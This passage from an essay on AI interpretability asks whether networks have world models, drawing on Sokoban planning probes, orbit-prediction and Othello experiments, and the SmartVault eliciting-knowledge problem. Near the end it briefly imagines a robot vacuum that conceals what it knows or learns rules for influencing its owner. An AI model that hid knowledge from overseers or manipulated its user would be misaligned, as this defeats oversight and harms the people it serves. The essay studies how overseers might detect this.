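The random patterns were a necessary control. They succeeded up to a third of the time, presumably because almost any disturbance can sometimes drive the network off the short route. The probe patterns did much better, even though they marked only the start of the long route and left the network to find the rest.

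The network's plans varied in quality, and some lacked a necessary step. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans they read from it predicted its actions better. Early in training, the network's ability to benefit from waiting grew along with the accuracy of the probes. These results fit the view that knowledge is a matter of degree much better than the view that it is all-or-nothing.

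Internal evidence can also add to what the theorems show. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this network, because Sokoban has irreversible moves and the network pursues only one kind of goal. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the network predicts the results of its moves, but the network seems to do so. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in another game and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

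### Orbits without gravity

A network can also do extremely well at a task without learning the theory scientists would use to explain it. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They wanted to know whether the network was more like Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, or like Newton, who explained them. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

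F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little further training, this time to predict forces. If it had already learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor.

They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers in five separate samples. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on the distance. The same method recovered Newton's law in every sample when applied to a comparison model that had the planets' masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

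This comparison somewhat favours the other model. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and shows up mainly as a slight wobble of its sun. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, but the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance, so it may have had no way to work out the mass of many planets. However, three of the five formulas also leave out the distance between planet and sun, which the network could have calculated from the positions, so missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

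The original task also did not require Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry would have been enough to predict its path. A defender of the universal view can say that the network knew what its task required. Even so, the different formulas suggest that it handled forces with a collection of separate local rules.

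Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test of how a network learns something new. Suppose we label every possible Othello board 0 or 1 at random, show a network a few lists of moves with the labels of the resulting boards, and ask it to label other lists. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

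A network of the type used in most language models scored 0.70 for lists that led to the same board and 0.62 for lists that led to different boards. The same type of network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any training on Othello. Learning to predict legal moves therefore did not make it more likely to generalise by board, although its preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. After training, four other types of network did better on lists that led to the same board but worse on lists that led to different boards.

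This is partly because the networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the right moves. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so to keep predicting correctly, a network must be able to distinguish them, either from its activations or by going back over the list of moves. The test shows what a network uses when it learns a new task, which may be much less than a probe could find in it.

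Networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour had more discs. So a patchwork can be more or less complete, and we can measure how complete it is. A patchwork also isn't inevitable. Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and recovered the correct law of gravity from orbital data.

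These results cast some doubt on the argument that the SmartVault's predictor must know about tampering because it can predict the video. If the predictor works like the orbit network, it might predict the video using many local rules, none of which represents tampering as such. A direct translator would then have no knowledge of tampering to translate. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would be messy and might rely on simple heuristics. They study a tidy one because any solution should at least work in that case. But anyone questioning a real system must first find out whether it has the relevant knowledge.

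### What each view advises

If the universal view is correct, the owner of the vacuum can learn something about its knowledge from what it achieves. If it stays out of people's way in many households, even when their routines change, it must have some information about where people are or what they are likely to do. Its success sets a lower limit on what it knows, and for agents with many goals, the theorems quantify that limit.

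The lower limit covers only what the task requires, as the orbit network shows. Failing a test doesn't set an upper limit, because a vacuum that fails may be concealing what it knows, may be planning badly, or may have knowledge that the test didn't call for. Even a defender of the universal view would therefore need to look inside the vacuum before concluding that it has no model of psychology.

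If the graded view is correct, the owner must first rule out other explanations for the vacuum's success, such as an easy environment or a rule the designer built in. She would then need internal evidence about each kind of knowledge that worries her. She could check whether a simple probe predicts her moods much better from the vacuum's activations than from its camera images. If so, she could alter those activations to see whether the vacuum behaves differently toward her. She could then move it to another house to see whether it can apply what it has learned to people it has not encountered.

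The experiments give little support to the idea that a system either has a world model or lacks one. The Sokoban network's plans improved by degrees, while the orbit network was excellent at one task and very poor at a closely related one. Lu and colleagues' maze agent knew some parts of its maze accurately and others poorly. A defender of the universal view can accept these results, but they imply that finding one piece of knowledge in a system doesn't give much reason to expect another.

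For Flint's purposes, even patchy knowledge may be a problem. A robot vacuum might have no general model of psychology but still have learned a few rules for influencing the one person who lives with it. Tests on strangers in another house would not reveal these rules, so the owner would also need to look for knowledge that works only in her own home.
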